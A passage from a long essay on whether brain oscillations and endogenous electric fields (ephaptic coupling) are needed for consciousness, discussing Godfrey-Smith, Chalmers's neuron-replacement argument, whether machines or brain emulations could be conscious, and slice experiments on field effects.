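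Both readings predict that rhythms will change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, so more such correlations do little to decide between them. This weakens the comparison between species that Godfrey-Smith relies on. Complex brains evolved separately in arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods, yet similar large-scale patterns occur in all three groups. The association with states such as sleep also recurs across groups. Yap, Grabowska and colleagues (2017), in *Oscillatory brain activity in spontaneous and induced sleep stages in flies*, linked a rhythm of 7 to 10 hertz to one stage of fly sleep. But if neurons oscillate easily, rhythms would occur wherever there are neurons, and would change whenever sleep or arousal changes their activity.

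Rhythms also occur in jellyfish-like animals that are probably not conscious, such as *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons. Godfrey-Smith expects consciousness to come in degrees, without a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious animals. If so, simple rhythms in *Hydra* do not contradict the view that rhythms matter to experience, but they are weak evidence that *Hydra* has experience.

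Experiments that change a rhythm are more informative. *Network synchrony creates neural filters promoting quiescence in Drosophila* (2025) reports slow waves that are coherent between two networks in the fly brain, one that registers the need for sleep and one that promotes movement. When the researchers imitated these coherent waves, flies responded less to things they saw. This result is hard to reconcile with the byproduct reading, at least for this rhythm. It fits the housekeeping reading very well, because a filter that helps a fly rest is a clear example of general management. The effect also depends on the timing of activity in identified groups of cells, so it does not show that anything beyond a network is involved.

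Godfrey-Smith cites human studies in which electrical stimulation through the scalp made a slow oscillation more synchronous and people did better on memory tasks. The current acts on the membranes of neurons, and better-timed spikes could explain the improvement. To show that a rhythm does more than keep the brain working, an experiment would have to change the rhythm without changing arousal or average firing rates, and find that the content of experience changed, which none of the studies above did.

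### Block's objection about flickering lights

The philosopher Ned Block put an objection to Godfrey-Smith. People spend much of their lives under electric lights that flicker at various frequencies, and the flicker might disturb the brain's oscillations. If those oscillations matter a great deal to consciousness, why does the lighting have no obvious effect on experience? Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open. The question is especially awkward for him because the fly experiments rely on flicker showing up in the brain's electrical activity.

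However, flicker can drive brain activity without disrupting the rhythms already there. In *Probing cortical excitability using rapid frequency tagging*, people viewed images that flickered at 63 and 78 hertz. The visual cortex responded at the same frequencies, and more strongly when people attended to the flickering object. The slower alpha rhythm, at around 10 hertz, still changed with attention in its usual way. Lamps on mains electricity typically flicker at 100 or 120 hertz, faster than the images in that study, so they may not disrupt the relevant rhythms either.

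The fly recordings also suggest that how the brain responds to flicker depends on its own activity. In *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain*, the strength of the response varied with the fly's behavioural state, how noticeable the stimulus was and what the fly had seen before. This agrees with Godfrey-Smith's picture, in which stimuli modulate ongoing activity rather than simply imposing their own pattern.

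Slower flicker does have effects. *40 Hz audiovisual stimulation improves sustained attention and related brain oscillations* (2026) reports that healthy adults were faster and more accurate in a vigilance task during 40-hertz flicker than under constant light or a sham treatment. Their gamma activity rose and their slow delta activity fell, and those with lower delta performed better. Bright strobing at around 10 hertz can make people see patterns and colours that are not there.

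These results answer much of Block's objection, since the flicker of ordinary lamps may be too fast to matter and slower flicker does alter attention or perception. But they are not strong evidence for NDS. Flicker acts first on the eye and then through ordinary synapses, so any theory in which visual neurons contribute to vision would also predict that strobing changes what people see.

### The many-sided character of experience

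Godfrey-Smith makes a separate argument based on what experience is like. A person attending to a voice may also be aware of other sounds, the position of their body, their mood and their energy level. He calls the total way things feel at a moment an experiential profile. Some scientists claim that a person can be consciously aware of only one thing at a time, but he finds this hard to believe.

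He sees a matching structure in the brain. Large-scale patterns are already under way before a stimulus arrives, and sights, touches, posture and mood all modulate them at once, so each influence alters a state that the others have also shaped. If experience depends on that shared state, that would help explain why it has a centre and a background, and why a mood affects all of it.

Godfrey-Smith uses this match to argue for his view over Block's suggestion that consciousness might depend on the constant alternation in nervous systems between electrical signals within cells and chemical signals between them. Godfrey-Smith replies that chemical synapses make good engineering sense because they let an animal rewire itself through experience, but he cannot see how the alternation would explain feeling. He thinks large-scale patterns at least have the right form to explain it.

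The match is suggestive, but it is not specific to electrical rhythms. In any densely connected network with feedback, many inputs can alter one overall state, and each input's effect depends on the others. A purely synaptic network or a program could have this structure. The argument supports the idea that experience depends on some global, modulated state, but it does not show that this state has to consist of diffuse electrical activity. Godfrey-Smith presents this part of his view as more speculative and based on everyday life rather than experiments.

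### What a machine would need

In 2023 Godfrey-Smith said that a conscious machine would need large-scale, diffuse patterns like those in brains, a network of interactions, and ways for stimuli to disturb its overall state. It would also need a point of view, with senses, actions and processing that connects them. The machine would have to have all of this physically, not merely model it in a program. Large language models lack both the dynamics and the point of view. Robots with good senses come closer to having a point of view, but ordinary computers control them.

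The 2026 essay is more specific about the hardware. Godfrey-Smith writes that the sizes and shapes of the machine's parts would have to affect how its rhythms keep going, and that the nodes of its network would need something resembling cell membranes. As far as he knows, no existing hardware is like this.

A biological neuron's size and shape influence the electrical rhythms it can sustain. A large membrane needs more charge than a small one for the same change in voltage, and a long, thin dendrite delays and weakens a signal more than a short, thick one. In a digital simulation, the programmer enters these properties as numbers, and the processor's shape does not affect the result.

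Mixed-signal chips such as BrainScaleS-2 fall between these cases, because each of their neurons has a capacitor that is at least a simple counterpart of a membrane. If many neurons oscillated together, the rhythm would be a real rise and fall of charge. But each neuron's behaviour depends mainly on its circuit values, and spikes travel as digital signals, so the chip's overall layout need not shape the rhythm as anatomy does in a brain. Whether such a chip comes close to meeting the conditions depends on how closely the nodes must resemble a membrane, which Godfrey-Smith does not say.

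His conditions also differ from field-level coupling, because he requires parts whose form matters but not a shared medium that sums their activity. A chip could pass electric fields between its elements without having anything like a membrane, and a machine with membrane-like nodes might sustain large-scale rhythms through wires alone.

Godfrey-Smith treats his view as a form of biological naturalism, which he defines as the claim that a system's physical make-up affects what it does in ways that matter to having a mind. Relevant factors might include electrical oscillations and the goal-directedness of individual cells. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the term more strictly. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and allows that life need not be based on carbon. He considers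 conscious machines unlikely on the present path but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. A non-living machine with the right electrical rhythms could be conscious on Godfrey-Smith's view, but not on Seth's.

Seth does not locate consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field either. He mentions fields when recounting Godfrey-Smith's 2016 argument against replacing neurons one by one with silicon parts. In that argument, the replacements would alter several influences on neural activity, including electromagnetic fields, metabolism and the fine timing of events.

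## The functionalist view that a substitute for the field would do

Hilary Putnam, who helped develop functionalism, took inspiration from the way different computers can run the same program (Shiller, 2023, *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*). For a functionalist, the brain's electric field matters to experience only through what it does.

On the functionalist view, if the endogenous field alters spiking through ephaptic coupling, it is one more influence on neurons, alongside synapses and gap junctions, and a system that reproduced this influence by other means would lose nothing. If the field does not alter spiking, the system can leave it out.

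The argument needs a small correction. A field might alter transmitter release at the sensitive tips of axons without altering whether the cell fires, so a functionalist should count any effect on what neurons do later.

Pockett would reject the argument even after this correction, because she thinks a system without the field lacks the experience, whatever effects the field has. Functionalists therefore need a separate reason to think that experience depends on causal organisation, and the best-known one comes from a thought experiment about replacing neurons.

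### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience, a principle he calls organizational invariance. A functional organisation consists of components, their possible states, and rules for how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs. It does not specify what the components are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons is probably sufficient.

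Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of bright red. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system has the same functional organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same local job, then replace its neighbour, and continue until the whole brain is silicon. The organisation stays the same throughout, and so does the behaviour.
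3. Since experience is present at the start and absent at the end, it must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, swapping a single neuron can switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law has a jump of this kind.
5. If it fades, someone midway through the series sees dull pink while insisting that he sees bright red. He is rational and attentive, and nothing is wrong with his thinking, yet he is mistaken about nearly everything he feels.
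6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the silicon system probably has experience after all.

Chalmers adds a second version of the argument to show that the experience would also be of the same kind. If silicon gave a person blue experiences where neurons gave red ones, at some point in the series, replacing no more than a tenth of the brain would make a noticeable difference. Surgeons could install a silicon copy of that tenth as a backup, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue and back, but the person would never notice, because the functional organisation would be the same in both positions.

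Chalmers presents these as arguments from plausibility, not proofs. Ned Block thinks they beg the question, because the dispute is about whether experience can change while behaviour stays the same. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the arguments as proofs, but rejecting the conclusion still means accepting that a person could be rational and badly wrong about their own experience. Pockett can accept this more easily than McFadden can, because she already denies that experiences cause people's reports.

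### What a replacement part must do about fields

Chalmers equips his chip with tiny sensors that take in electrical signals and ions, and with devices that turn its results into electrical and chemical outputs. He adds that if glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, play a significant role, the surgeons must treat them as components and replace them too. The same reasoning applies to fields. If ephaptic coupling affects neurons, the chip must respond to its neighbours' fields as the neuron did. To do this, it must sense the voltage at several places, because a field's effect depends on its direction and on the cell's shape. The chip must also drive currents through the surrounding fluid that match the neuron's own. Otherwise the field around the remaining cells will change, and they will behave differently.

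A chip without these abilities would do little harm at first. In a synchronous group of 10,000 similar cells, each supplies about one ten-thousandth of the field. If chips that emit no field replaced a tenth of the group, a 0.5-millivolt voltage shift in the remaining neurons would fall to about 0.45 millivolts. The last biological neuron would lose almost the whole shift. Tests that replace only a few cells could therefore miss an error that matters when thousands are replaced.

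Fields also complicate Chalmers's claim that a part's position, like other low-level properties, can change while its functional role stays the same. When neurons interact through a field, their positions affect their roles, so the functional organisation must include the strength of every such interaction. The chips could still sit anywhere, as long as the system applied the strengths that the original positions produced.

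As the replacement proceeds, Chalmers allows neighbouring chips to drop the sensors between them and exchange digital signals directly. They could also calculate their fields' effects on each other, but they would still have to emit a field for the living cells nearby. A large block of chips could use electrodes on its surface to push the right currents into the fluid and produce the same field outside as the tissue it replaced. It would not need to copy the currents inside that tissue. The field inside could disappear while every remaining neuron behaved as before, and once no neurons remained, the surgeons could switch off the electrodes too.

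A field theorist can agree that experience continues as long as the chips reproduce the whole field. If calculation replaces the field, McFadden and Pockett must predict that experience disappears even though the person reports no change, whereas functionalists predict that it continues.

### Small differences that accumulate

Godfrey-Smith denies that the organisation would stay the same. He argues that functional similarity comes in degrees, and that a part made of different material never does exactly what a neuron does. It may act a millisecond late, or leave two parallel processes slightly less synchronised. These differences accumulate with each replacement, so behaviour also changes in small ways. He sees no reason to assume that experience is unaffected, and suggests it might change a little at first and then a lot.

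Godfrey-Smith credits this line of thought to the philosopher Rosa Cao. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that what a part does limits what it can be made of. In her view, the brain's metabolism and signalling are so intertwined that few other materials, if any, could do everything a neuron does. She also counts a neuron's changes to itself as part of its output, because they alter how it responds later. A chip that replaced the field therefore could not rely on a fixed formula. Dendrites grow and retract over months, and each change of shape alters both the field a neuron produces and how it responds to other neurons' fields.

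Cao points out that her argument is compatible with organizational invariance. She doubts that different materials can have the brain's organisation, and Chalmers's principle concerns only systems that do have it. Chalmers accepts that silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle if silicon could not duplicate what neurons do. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could hold even if only systems made of neurons, glia and similar materials were conscious. Shiller considers the evidence for such a limit weak, because neural networks running on ordinary circuits are so capable. Their abilities show that circuits can do many of the tasks brains do, but not that circuits can match a brain's organisation in fine detail.

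Godfrey-Smith's reply that differences can accumulate means we can't be sure that nothing changes, but it gives no reason to expect experience to fade. He accepts that a tiny difference in timing would make only a tiny difference to experience. If that holds generally, experience should fade badly only after the functional differences have become large, and large differences should show in what the person says and does. He acknowledges that his reply does not show that biological details matter, and that a computer of today's design might still reproduce everything that matters much.

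### Staying within the brain's noise

Godfrey-Smith reports that Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, answers the problem of small differences by saying that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for duplicating cognitive capacities. Random processes in the brain can make the same operation give slightly different results on different occasions, so a duplicate only has to give a result that the brain itself could have given. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity, so comparing single operations misses differences that build up over time.

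Noise makes many small errors in a duplicate tolerable, but it is a weak reason for leaving out a field, because a field pushes many neurons at once. Suppose that noise typically moves each neuron's voltage by 2 millivolts, independently of the others, and that the field raises all of them by 0.5 millivolts. The missing 0.5 millivolts would be hard to notice in one neuron, but averaging over 10,000 neurons shrinks the noise to 0.02 millivolts and leaves the missing shift at 0.5. A duplicate without the field could therefore keep every neuron within its normal range while the population average fell outside its own. Real neurons share some of their noise, so averaging removes less of it, but a duplicate still has to match the behaviour of populations as well as that of single cells.

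An approximate substitute for the field could meet this standard if its errors were small and independent across neurons. A consistent error would be more serious, particularly if it changed which neurons fire together and therefore which synapses strengthen. That would be the kind of lasting change Godfrey-Smith has in mind.

Experiments can settle much of this dispute by measuring how much endogenous fields change what neurons do, and by testing whether cancelling those changes affects perception, memory or learning. They can also establish how precise a substitute must be and whether hardware can achieve that precision. Block suggests that some influences between neurons, such as the slow spread of transmitter through the fluid, may be impossible to simulate in real time in so small a space. The speed of the field is a lesser obstacle, because membranes charge so slowly that a delay of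 a fraction of a millisecond in the substitute would usually make little difference.

No switching experiment can show whether a duplicate without the field would be conscious. Chalmers says there is no point in running one because we already know that the subject would report an unchanging red. He thinks this report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But a field theorist who accepts that the silicon circuit is a functional duplicate predicts the same report, so it would not favour either side.

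### How strong is the appeal to field topology?

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14 objections to the idea that digital machines could be conscious. Many target computational functionalism, the view that a system's computational organisation determines whether it is conscious. The paper classifies the level at which an objection applies separately from its force.

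The levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr. Level 1 is which outputs a system gives for which inputs, Level 2 is the procedure it uses to produce those outputs, and Level 3 is the physical structure that carries out the procedure. For example, two sorting programs that produce the same ordered list by different steps match at Level 1 but differ at Level 2.

An objection can have one of three degrees of force. At Degree 1, the claim is that consciousness depends on something besides computation, but digital machines might still have it. At Degree 2, the claim is that the right structure would be very difficult to realise in a digital machine, and at Degree 3, that it would be impossible.

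Campero and colleagues place the objection based on the topology of electromagnetic fields at Level 3, Degree 3, alongside integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure. They place Godfrey-Smith's and Cao's objections at Level 3, Degree 2, under biological complexity. They do not say which objections are correct, and they accept that some could reasonably be classified differently.

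Campero and colleagues' entry on fields combines several claims that do not all belong at Level 3. It covers ephaptic coupling, brain oscillations, McFadden's theory, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's proposal about closed pockets in the field. Campero and colleagues note that oscillations are compatible with computational functionalism. Ephaptic coupling is also compatible if only its effect on neurons matters, because a program can include that effect. Level 3 is right only for the claim that the physical field itself makes a system conscious.

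Degree 3 fits McFadden's prediction that conventional computers will never be conscious, but it may be too strong for the proposal about topology. A digital computer has real electromagnetic fields, whatever program it runs. If consciousness required only a field of a certain shape, a digital chip might have such a field by accident or by design. The program would then be irrelevant, but the machine could still be conscious, which is closer to Degree 1.

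The framework also concerns only digital machines. Campero and colleagues place the objection that consciousness needs analog processing at Level 2, Degree 3, and point out that this objection would not rule out neuromorphic AI.

### Ephaptic effects in a brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain and run a detailed software model of it. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for this through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They treated ephaptic coupling as a possible complication and estimated the computing resources needed to include it.

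Sandberg and Bostrom divided the tissue into cubes 10 micrometres across, a tenth of the distance over which they assumed voltages fade in the cortex's extracellular fluid. A human brain contains about 1.4 trillion such cubes. Each would need two vectors to describe its state and six numbers for its conductivity in different directions. At one byte per number, they estimated that this would require on the order of 10 terabytes of memory. One byte allows only 256 values, but even four bytes per number would keep the total below 70 terabytes. They expected the processing to take about as much computation as a detailed model of every neuron and glial cell, and called the addition "relatively manageable".

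The roadmap also contains a version of the noise answer. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy that starts with a tiny error may soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest that an emulation's errors need to be smaller than the brain's noise, so that its activity is practically indistinguishable from what the original brain might have done. They add that if coherent oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct simulation of those properties will produce the oscillations too. This would not satisfy Godfrey-Smith, who requires a machine to physically have the rhythms. Sandberg and Bostrom leave open whether an emulation would have a mind.

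In a summary table, they rated ephaptic effects as "possible" requirements for a successful emulation and rated the difficulty of including them as "medium". They gave glial cells the same chance of being needed, and rated changes in synaptic strength "very likely". They thought ephaptic effects would be local at most, because in most of the brain the extracellular space is large and myelin, the fatty insulation around many axons, blocks the current. Their examples of where the effects might occur included the olfactory system and nerve bundles that have lost their myelin.

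The roadmap also notes that everyday electric fields seem to have little effect on the nervous system. This is weak evidence about the brain's own fields, because little of an outside field gets into the head. The roadmap mainly discusses currents from spikes passing through neighbouring cells, and it does not estimate the effect of the larger fields that thousands of synchronised neurons produce.

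## Whether the brain's own fields change when neurons fire

Experiments on slices of living brain tissue show that a field about as strong as the brain's own can shift the timing of spikes. It is less clear whether this happens with fast rhythms, or how much it happens in an intact brain, because in most of the experiments the researchers applied the field themselves.

### From touching axons to populations

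Hunt and MacIver credit Katz and Schmitt's 1940 work with the first systematic evidence that an impulse in one nerve fibre affects the fibre next to it. A single impulse has very little effect on the neighbouring fibre, but *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* (Schlötter, Maret and Kleineidam, 2023) notes that impulses travelling together along parallel fibres can synchronise. In 1942, Arvanitaki reported that activity in a giant axon could evoke a response in a resting axon that touched it, after a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds.

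Giant axons pressed together are unusually well suited to ephaptic coupling. In the cortex, where cells are much smaller, the field has to come from many cells at once. Hunt and MacIver describe experiments from the 1980s in which J. J. Miller's group found that the combined field of a population of cells could make pyramidal cells fire in slices of rodent hippocampus. This happens when very many cells fire almost together, whereas ordinary brain rhythms produce weaker fields.

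### How a small shift in voltage moves a spike

A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. If synaptic input is raising the voltage at a steady rate s, and a field adds a small shift ΔV, the neuron reaches threshold earlier by

Δt = ΔV/s

If the input raises the voltage by 10 millivolts in 100 milliseconds, a shift of 0.5 millivolts brings the spike forward by 5 milliseconds. If a burst of synchronous input raises the voltage ten times as fast, the same shift brings the spike forward by only 0.5 milliseconds. The neuron would have fired without the field in either case. Fields therefore have most influence on neurons whose voltage rises slowly towards threshold.

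An oscillating field depolarises the cell body for half of each cycle and hyperpolarises it for the other half, so some spikes come earlier and others later. Over many cycles, the spikes cluster around one phase of the oscillation, an effect called entrainment. The total number of spikes hardly changes because the two halves of the cycle roughly cancel, so counting spikes alone would not reveal the effect.

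### Single neurons in a weak field

In 2011, Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues measured entrainment in slices of rat cortex. Their apparatus could position 12 glass pipettes independently around a cell. One pipette passed an oscillating current into the fluid 50 to 150 micrometres from a layer 5 pyramidal cell, another recorded the voltage inside the cell body, and several more recorded the voltage just outside it. They subtracted the outside voltage from the inside voltage to get the voltage across the membrane. They also blocked the main synaptic receptors with drugs, and looked for signs of gap junctions but found none.

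The fields at the cell body ranged from about 0.7 to 6 V/m and changed its membrane voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts. At 3 V/m the change was about 0.16 millivolts. To test whether the field affected spiking, the researchers injected a steady current into 25 cells, which made them fire two to four times a second, and compared nine-second runs with and without the field. The number of spikes stayed the same. But when the field oscillated once a second, the spikes came more often at one phase of the cycle, even with the weakest field.

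Vector length, a measure of this bias, is 0 if spikes fall evenly across the cycle and 1 if they all fall at the same phase. It rose from 0.046 in the weakest field to 0.145 in the strongest. If the chance of a spike varied over the cycle like a sine wave, a spike in the weakest field would have been about 20 percent more likely at the best phase than at the worst, and a spike in the strongest field about 80 percent more likely. The field reliably biased the timing of spikes, but most spikes would have been hard to tell from those of an undisturbed cell.

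The same group also recorded from four neighbouring neurons at once. With synapses still blocked, a shared field oscillating once a second shifted the spikes of all four towards the same phase. A shared field can thus align the spikes of unconnected neurons, although in this experiment the field came from a pipette and not from the neurons.

Entrainment weakened as the field oscillated faster. It was still detectable at 8 hertz, but at 30 hertz it required a field of 5.6 V/m. By Liu and colleagues' figures, slow and theta rhythms are strong enough to entrain pyramidal cells. But *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* cites a natural strength of only 0.5 V/m for gamma rhythms, about a tenth of what entrainment would require. This is another problem for McFadden's reliance on gamma.

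Lee, Kozalakis and colleagues (2023), in *Cell class-specific electric field entrainment of neural activity*, found a more complicated pattern. The team, which again included Anastassiou and Koch, recorded from pyramidal cells and two classes of inhibitory neuron in mouse visual cortex, and also tested cells from mouse hippocampus and human cortex. Pyramidal cells entrained to fields at both 8 and 140 hertz. Inhibitory neurons containing the protein somatostatin entrained at 30 hertz and above, while those containing parvalbumin entrained strongly only at 140 hertz. The field shifted the membrane voltage by about 0.3 millivolts in all three classes, so the difference probably lies in how the cells fire. Both inhibitory classes fire fast, and entrainment depended strongly on a cell's firing rate.

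Most of Lee and colleagues' results come from their strongest current, which produced a field of about 23 V/m near the cell body. They call this physiological, but it exceeds even Liu and colleagues' figures for hippocampal sharp waves. They also report that their weakest current, which produced a field of only 1 to 2 V/m, entrained cells across the frequencies they tested. That conflicts with the 2011 finding that pyramidal cells need several V/m to be entrained at 30 Hz. Differences in the animals or in how strongly the researchers drove the cells might explain the conflict, but neither experiment shows whether they do.

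The position of the stimulating pipette also matters. In *Sensitivity of coherent oscillations in rat hippocampus to AC electric fields*, Deans, Powell and Jefferys (2007) applied a nearly uniform field between parallel electrodes and found that fast oscillations changed the membrane voltage less than slow ones. Anastassiou's group found no such loss up to 100 hertz and attributed the difference to better measurement just outside the cell body. The shape of the field probably contributes too, because near a pipette tip the field changes sharply from one part of a cell to another. Charge then has to move only a short way inside the cell, so the membrane can follow a fast rhythm.

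The same geometry may explain why compact inhibitory neurons responded as much as long pyramidal cells. Aberra and colleagues' models had predicted almost no shift for some small interneurons in a uniform field. A wide sheet of synchronised cells produces a field that varies more gradually than a pipette's, so results from a nearby pipette may overstate how well the brain's own fields entrain interneurons, or any neuron at high frequency.

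### Feeding a slice's activity back to it

The experiments on single cells left out synapses, which might amplify a small effect. If a field brings thousands of neurons slightly closer to threshold at the same moment, a few will fire early and excite others. In *Endogenous Electric Fields May Guide Neocortical Network Activity*, Fröhlich and McCormick (2010) tested networks with working synapses in slices of ferret visual cortex, which produce a slow oscillation by themselves, like that of deep sleep.

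Weak fields strengthened and entrained the oscillation. The fields included sine waves and, according to *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights*, waveforms recorded earlier in living animals. Ruffini and colleagues put the threshold for an effect at 0.5 V/m, which is weaker than the fields that slow oscillations naturally produce in the neocortex.

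Fröhlich and McCormick then used a computer to monitor the slice's activity and adjust the applied field in response, in real time. A field that imitated the slice's own made the slow waves stronger and more regular. A field of the same strength but opposite polarity disrupted them, as McCormick explains in Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out*. The researchers regard this as direct evidence of a feedback loop between neural activity and the endogenous field.

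The result shows what such a loop can do, but electronics supplied part of the loop. An opposing field above the threshold could weaken the rhythm even if the slice's own field had no effect. The experiment would show that the slice's own field matters only if the opposing field closely cancelled it at the neurons, without leaving a net field in the other direction. However, a slice contains fewer synchronised cells than intact cortex and its currents can escape into the surrounding bath, so its own field may be weaker than the field in a living brain. Slice experiments could therefore underestimate the natural effect as well as exaggerate it.

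### Waves that cross a cut

If neurons respond to other neurons across a complete cut, the field affecting them comes from living tissue. In *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically*, Chiang and colleagues (2019) studied slow waves in slices cut along the length of the mouse hippocampus. The waves recurred less than once a second and travelled at about 0.1 metres per second. Blocking chemical synapses or gap junctions did not change their speed.

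The waves also crossed a cut in the tissue. The researchers pulled the two pieces apart, saw a clear gap under a microscope and put them back together, according to a passage quoted in Palomar College's *Neuroscientists Say They’ve Found an Entirely New Form of Neural Communication*. Durand, whose laboratory at Case Western Reserve University did the experiment, writes in *Neural WiFi* that waves could cross a gap of up to about 400 micrometres, beyond which the field was too weak.

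Activity that crosses a cut in brain tissue may be carried by ions rather than a field. *Propagation of non-synaptic epileptiform activity across a lesion in rat hippocampal slices* (Lian, Bikson and colleagues, 2001), which Durand co-wrote, reports that seizure-like bursts stayed synchronised across a complete cut. Each burst released potassium, which diffused across the cut and made neurons on the other side more likely to fire. A thin film placed in the cut abolished the synchrony. That result doesn't rule out a field, because a film can obstruct current as well as ions, but a puff of potassium chloride also started a burst that crossed the cut.

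The best reason to think Chiang's waves were different is their speed. An ion takes roughly x²/2D to diffuse a distance x, where D is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for potassium in water. Potassium would therefore need about 2.5 seconds to cross 100 micrometres, while a wave at 0.1 metres per second takes a millisecond. To cross 400 micrometres, potassium would need 40 seconds and the wave 4 milliseconds. Diffusion could still make the tissue more excitable between waves, but it could not carry each wave across a gap that wide.

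Durand's group also built what he calls a field clamp, in which sensors measured the field in the tissue and electrodes produced an opposite field to cancel it. The wave stopped where the clamp acted. Applied fields of 1 to 5 V/m, the range measured in the tissue, could speed up or slow down the wave. These tests address the cause more directly than the cut does, though a clamp cancels the field accurately only near its sensors and may create unwanted fields elsewhere.

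Durand concludes that endogenous fields can excite neurons, not just adjust the timing of neurons that other inputs are already exciting. This seems to conflict with the finding that even a field of 5 V/m changes the cell body's voltage by at most about 1 millivolt. But in Caltech's *Neurobiologists Find that Weak Electrical Fields in the Brain Help Neurons Fire*, Anastassiou says that fields can reach 100 V/m during seizures. A field of that strength would change the voltage by 10 to 20 millivolts, which is nearly enough to make a resting neuron fire.

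The slow waves probably depend on cells that are already close to starting a spike in their dendrites. *New form of neural communication at a distance* (Bownds, 2019) quotes a summary by Dickson that attributes the waves to NMDA receptor-dependent calcium spikes in dendrites. These receptors pass more current as the membrane depolarises, so a small depolarisation can start a response that reinforces itself. A field could trigger such a response without bringing a resting cell body to threshold. The wave would depend on the tissue's excitability as much as on the field. Some of the laboratory's earlier experiments blocked synapses by removing calcium from the fluid, which also makes neurons more excitable.

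*Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* reports a similar result with activity too weak to cause spikes. A laser set off waves of 5 to 50 hertz on one side of a complete cut, and in six slices they crossed it at 0.10 to 0.13 metres per second. Volume conduction alone would carry a voltage across with no measurable delay, so the slow crossing suggests that cells along the way were responding and passing the wave on. It does not show which property of the cells sets the wave's speed.

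The 2019 paper's title describes the mechanism only as "consistent with ephaptic coupling", but Hunt and MacIver call the experiment definitive proof of ephaptic transmission. The evidence from these slices is strong because several different tests implicate the field. Durand also reports preliminary results in which activity crossed a cut hippocampus in living mice, but these provide little evidence about how much the field contributes when the synapses are intact.

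### Synchrony between neighbouring pieces of cortex

*Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the endogenous field of one piece of cortex appeared to change the rhythm of another. The researchers cut slices of visual cortex in two, at right angles to the cortical layers, and left the halves touching. Each half then produced its own slow oscillation, about one cycle every four seconds. The researchers used small puffs of glutamate to make one half oscillate faster or slower and observed the other half.

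When the researchers raised or lowered the frequency in one half, the frequency in the other half moved the same way in 10 of 16 slices, although the two halves did not settle at exactly the same frequency. The change took about 17 seconds on average. In three further slices, the researchers turned one half upside down, so that its deep layers lay beside the other half's surface layers, and one half no longer followed the other. They argue that an interaction between dipoles predicts this, because pyramidal cells in the two halves then point in opposite directions.

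None of the three inverted slices showed the effect, but three are too few to be strong evidence that orientation matters. Six of the 16 normal slices also failed to show it, and at that rate three slices would all fail by chance about 5 percent of the time.

Potassium is also harder to rule out here than in Chiang's experiment, because 17 seconds is long enough for it to diffuse more than 100 micrometres through tissue. A half that oscillates faster releases more potassium, which could make the other half oscillate faster too. Turning one half over would not stop the diffusion, but potassium from an active layer would then reach a different and perhaps less excitable one. Rebollo and colleagues placed a sheet of Teflon between the halves and still recorded a voltage on the far side when one half was active. Since Teflon blocks chemicals, the voltage must have spread electrically, presumably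 around the sheet. That experiment tested how the voltage spreads, so it does not rule out potassium as the cause of the change in rhythm.

The recorded voltages were also very small. An evoked wave of about 530 microvolts fell to 6.7 microvolts at a distance of 1.5 millimetres and 3.5 microvolts at 3 millimetres. The average gradient between those two points is about 0.002 V/m, roughly 1/250 of the threshold that Ruffini and colleagues give for Fröhlich and McCormick's slices. The field was stronger beside the cut, and the gradient along the slice differs from the gradient along a pyramidal cell, so this figure is not the field at the neurons that mattered most. But it suggests that only neurons near the cut could have been exposed to a strong enough field. They would then have had to influence the rest of their half through ordinary synapses.

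Rebollo and colleagues' computer model includes this kind of amplification. Each half is a population of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, joined to the other half only by a dipole field, and the recurrent connections turn a very small depolarisation into a noticeable change in frequency. The ephaptic explanation could therefore work if the model's assumptions about how the field reaches the cells are right. Repeating the entrainment experiment while measuring potassium on both sides would help test this explanation.

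### Circuits arranged for strong coupling

In a few circuits, anatomy concentrates the field on a particular target, which makes the effect much larger. The Mauthner cells of fish are a pair of large neurons that trigger a rapid escape. Each one's axon begins inside a dense cap of tissue that resists the flow of current. When certain inhibitory neurons send impulses into the cap, the fluid there becomes more positive. This makes the inside of the axon more negative by comparison, so the cell is less likely to fire. Edwin Furshpan and Taro Furukawa described this inhibition in 1963.

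The cerebellum has a similar arrangement. Inhibitory neurons called basket cells wrap their axon endings around the start of a Purkinje cell's axon, where its spikes begin. In 2014 Antonin Blot and Boris Barbour reported that an impulse arriving in these endings inhibits the Purkinje cell electrically before the chemical synapse acts. A chemical synapse takes a fraction of a millisecond or more to release its transmitter and open channels, so the electrical coupling helps the cell respond sooner.

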